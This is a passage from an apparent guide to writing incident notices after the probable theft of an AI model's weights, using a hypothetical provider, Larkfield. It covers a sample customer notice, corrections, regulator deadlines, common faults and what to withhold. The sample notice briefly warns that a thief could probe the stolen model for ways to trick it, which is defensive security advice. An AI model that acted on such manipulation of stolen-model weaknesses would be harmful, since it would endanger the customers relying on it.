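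Larkfield uses all three levels of assurance in one paragraph. It checked the stored files, found no evidence about the modified models, and can't exclude anything before December. "Probably" is the right word for the theft because the traffic log records the number of bytes but not their contents.

By noon on Tuesday, Larkfield has checked the other 24 servers and can write to customers:

> This notice gives the facts as of 12:00 UTC on Tuesday 2 March 2027. Someone outside Larkfield has probably copied the weights of Larkfield 4.2. We have closed the account they used, and you can keep using the model. If your product reads email or other text from strangers and can act on it, please require a person to approve risky actions for now, because anyone with a copy of the model can look for ways to trick it without our seeing the attempts. Between Monday morning and 11:00 today we compared the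 weight files on every server with the signed originals, and all of them matched. We found no unexplained change to the weights, system prompt or filters in our records since 1 December. The account had no permission to read your conversations or keys, and we have found no sign that the intruder used another account. If you have a modified version of the model, we have found no evidence that anyone has copied it since 1 December. We have no older logs, so we cannot rule out earlier copying. If you trained your version on confidential data, please tell us and we will contact you individually. We know of no harm so far. We will write again by 12:00 UTC on Thursday 4 March.

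The customer's version puts the advice near the top and leaves out the file counts, the outside server and the suggestions to authorities. It includes more about the model's answers, because customers rely on them and the AI Office cares less about them. Both versions describe the theft as probable and include the same gap in the logs. Larkfield would lose a lot of trust if it told the AI Office that the whole model had probably been stolen but told customers about "an attempted intrusion".

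If the police call on Tuesday afternoon, the customer notice will be out of date three hours after Larkfield sent it. Larkfield should ask the police whether publication would harm their investigation, then write to customers again the same day: "Corrected at 17:00: police have told us that they link a copy of the model to an attack that injured a hospital patient. We have not seen their evidence." Larkfield should include the last sentence because the link is the police's assessment, which it hasn't confirmed.

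Larkfield filed on 1 March, so it must send the AI Office another update by 29 March. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, its final report is due by 29 June. By then Larkfield should be able to explain how the intruder got the password, or why it never found out.

### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded reassurance | "No customers were affected", with no records or dates | "We searched the storage logs from 1 December to 1 March and found no sign that..." |
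| Missing time range | Customers can't tell which days to recheck | "Between 22:10 on 26 February and 03:50 on 27 February (UTC)" |
| Silence after the first notice | Reporters and customers have to ask what happened next | "We will write again by noon on Thursday" |
| Unmarked correction | Two readers quote different versions of the same page | "Corrected on 30 July: the earlier version stated..." |
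| Early theory of motive | A later report contradicts it | "We do not yet know why" |

A reassurance with no stated limits is often the most harmful of these mistakes, because it can persuade a customer to skip a check. A missing time range leaves a careful customer rechecking months of work. The person approving a notice can catch both mistakes by asking how the company knows each reassuring sentence is true and which dates it covers.

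A failure to send updates is harder to catch in advance, because the first notice may look complete. A provider can prevent it by making one person responsible for sending the next update and putting the deadline in that person's calendar before the first notice goes out.

### What to withhold

A provider can reasonably withhold details of a flaw that others haven't fixed yet. In its first notice, OpenAI mentioned a previously unknown flaw in another company's software without naming the product. It named the product a week later, and Forlini reported that the vendor had confirmed a fix. The provider can also withhold how it detects intruders, and the names of employees and of victims who haven't agreed to be named. In its final report, OpenAI called the owner of one service that the models had used "Organization 1", and readers lost little by not knowing the real name.

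The provider shouldn't withhold the fact of the event, the affected versions, the dates or anything the recipient needs in order to act. An intruder who still has access could exploit publicly described gaps in the provider's logs to hide their activity. Until the provider has closed that access, it can give details of the gaps to the regulator and tell customers only that its records are incomplete. After that, it has no good reason to withhold the details from customers.

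Readers should be able to see when a notice or report leaves something out. When OpenAI removed details about how one model was trained, Wijk and colleagues marked the place and gave the reason in a bracketed note. A provider can do the same with wording such as "We are withholding details of how the intruder got in until other companies have fixed the same flaw. We expect to publish them by 15 April."
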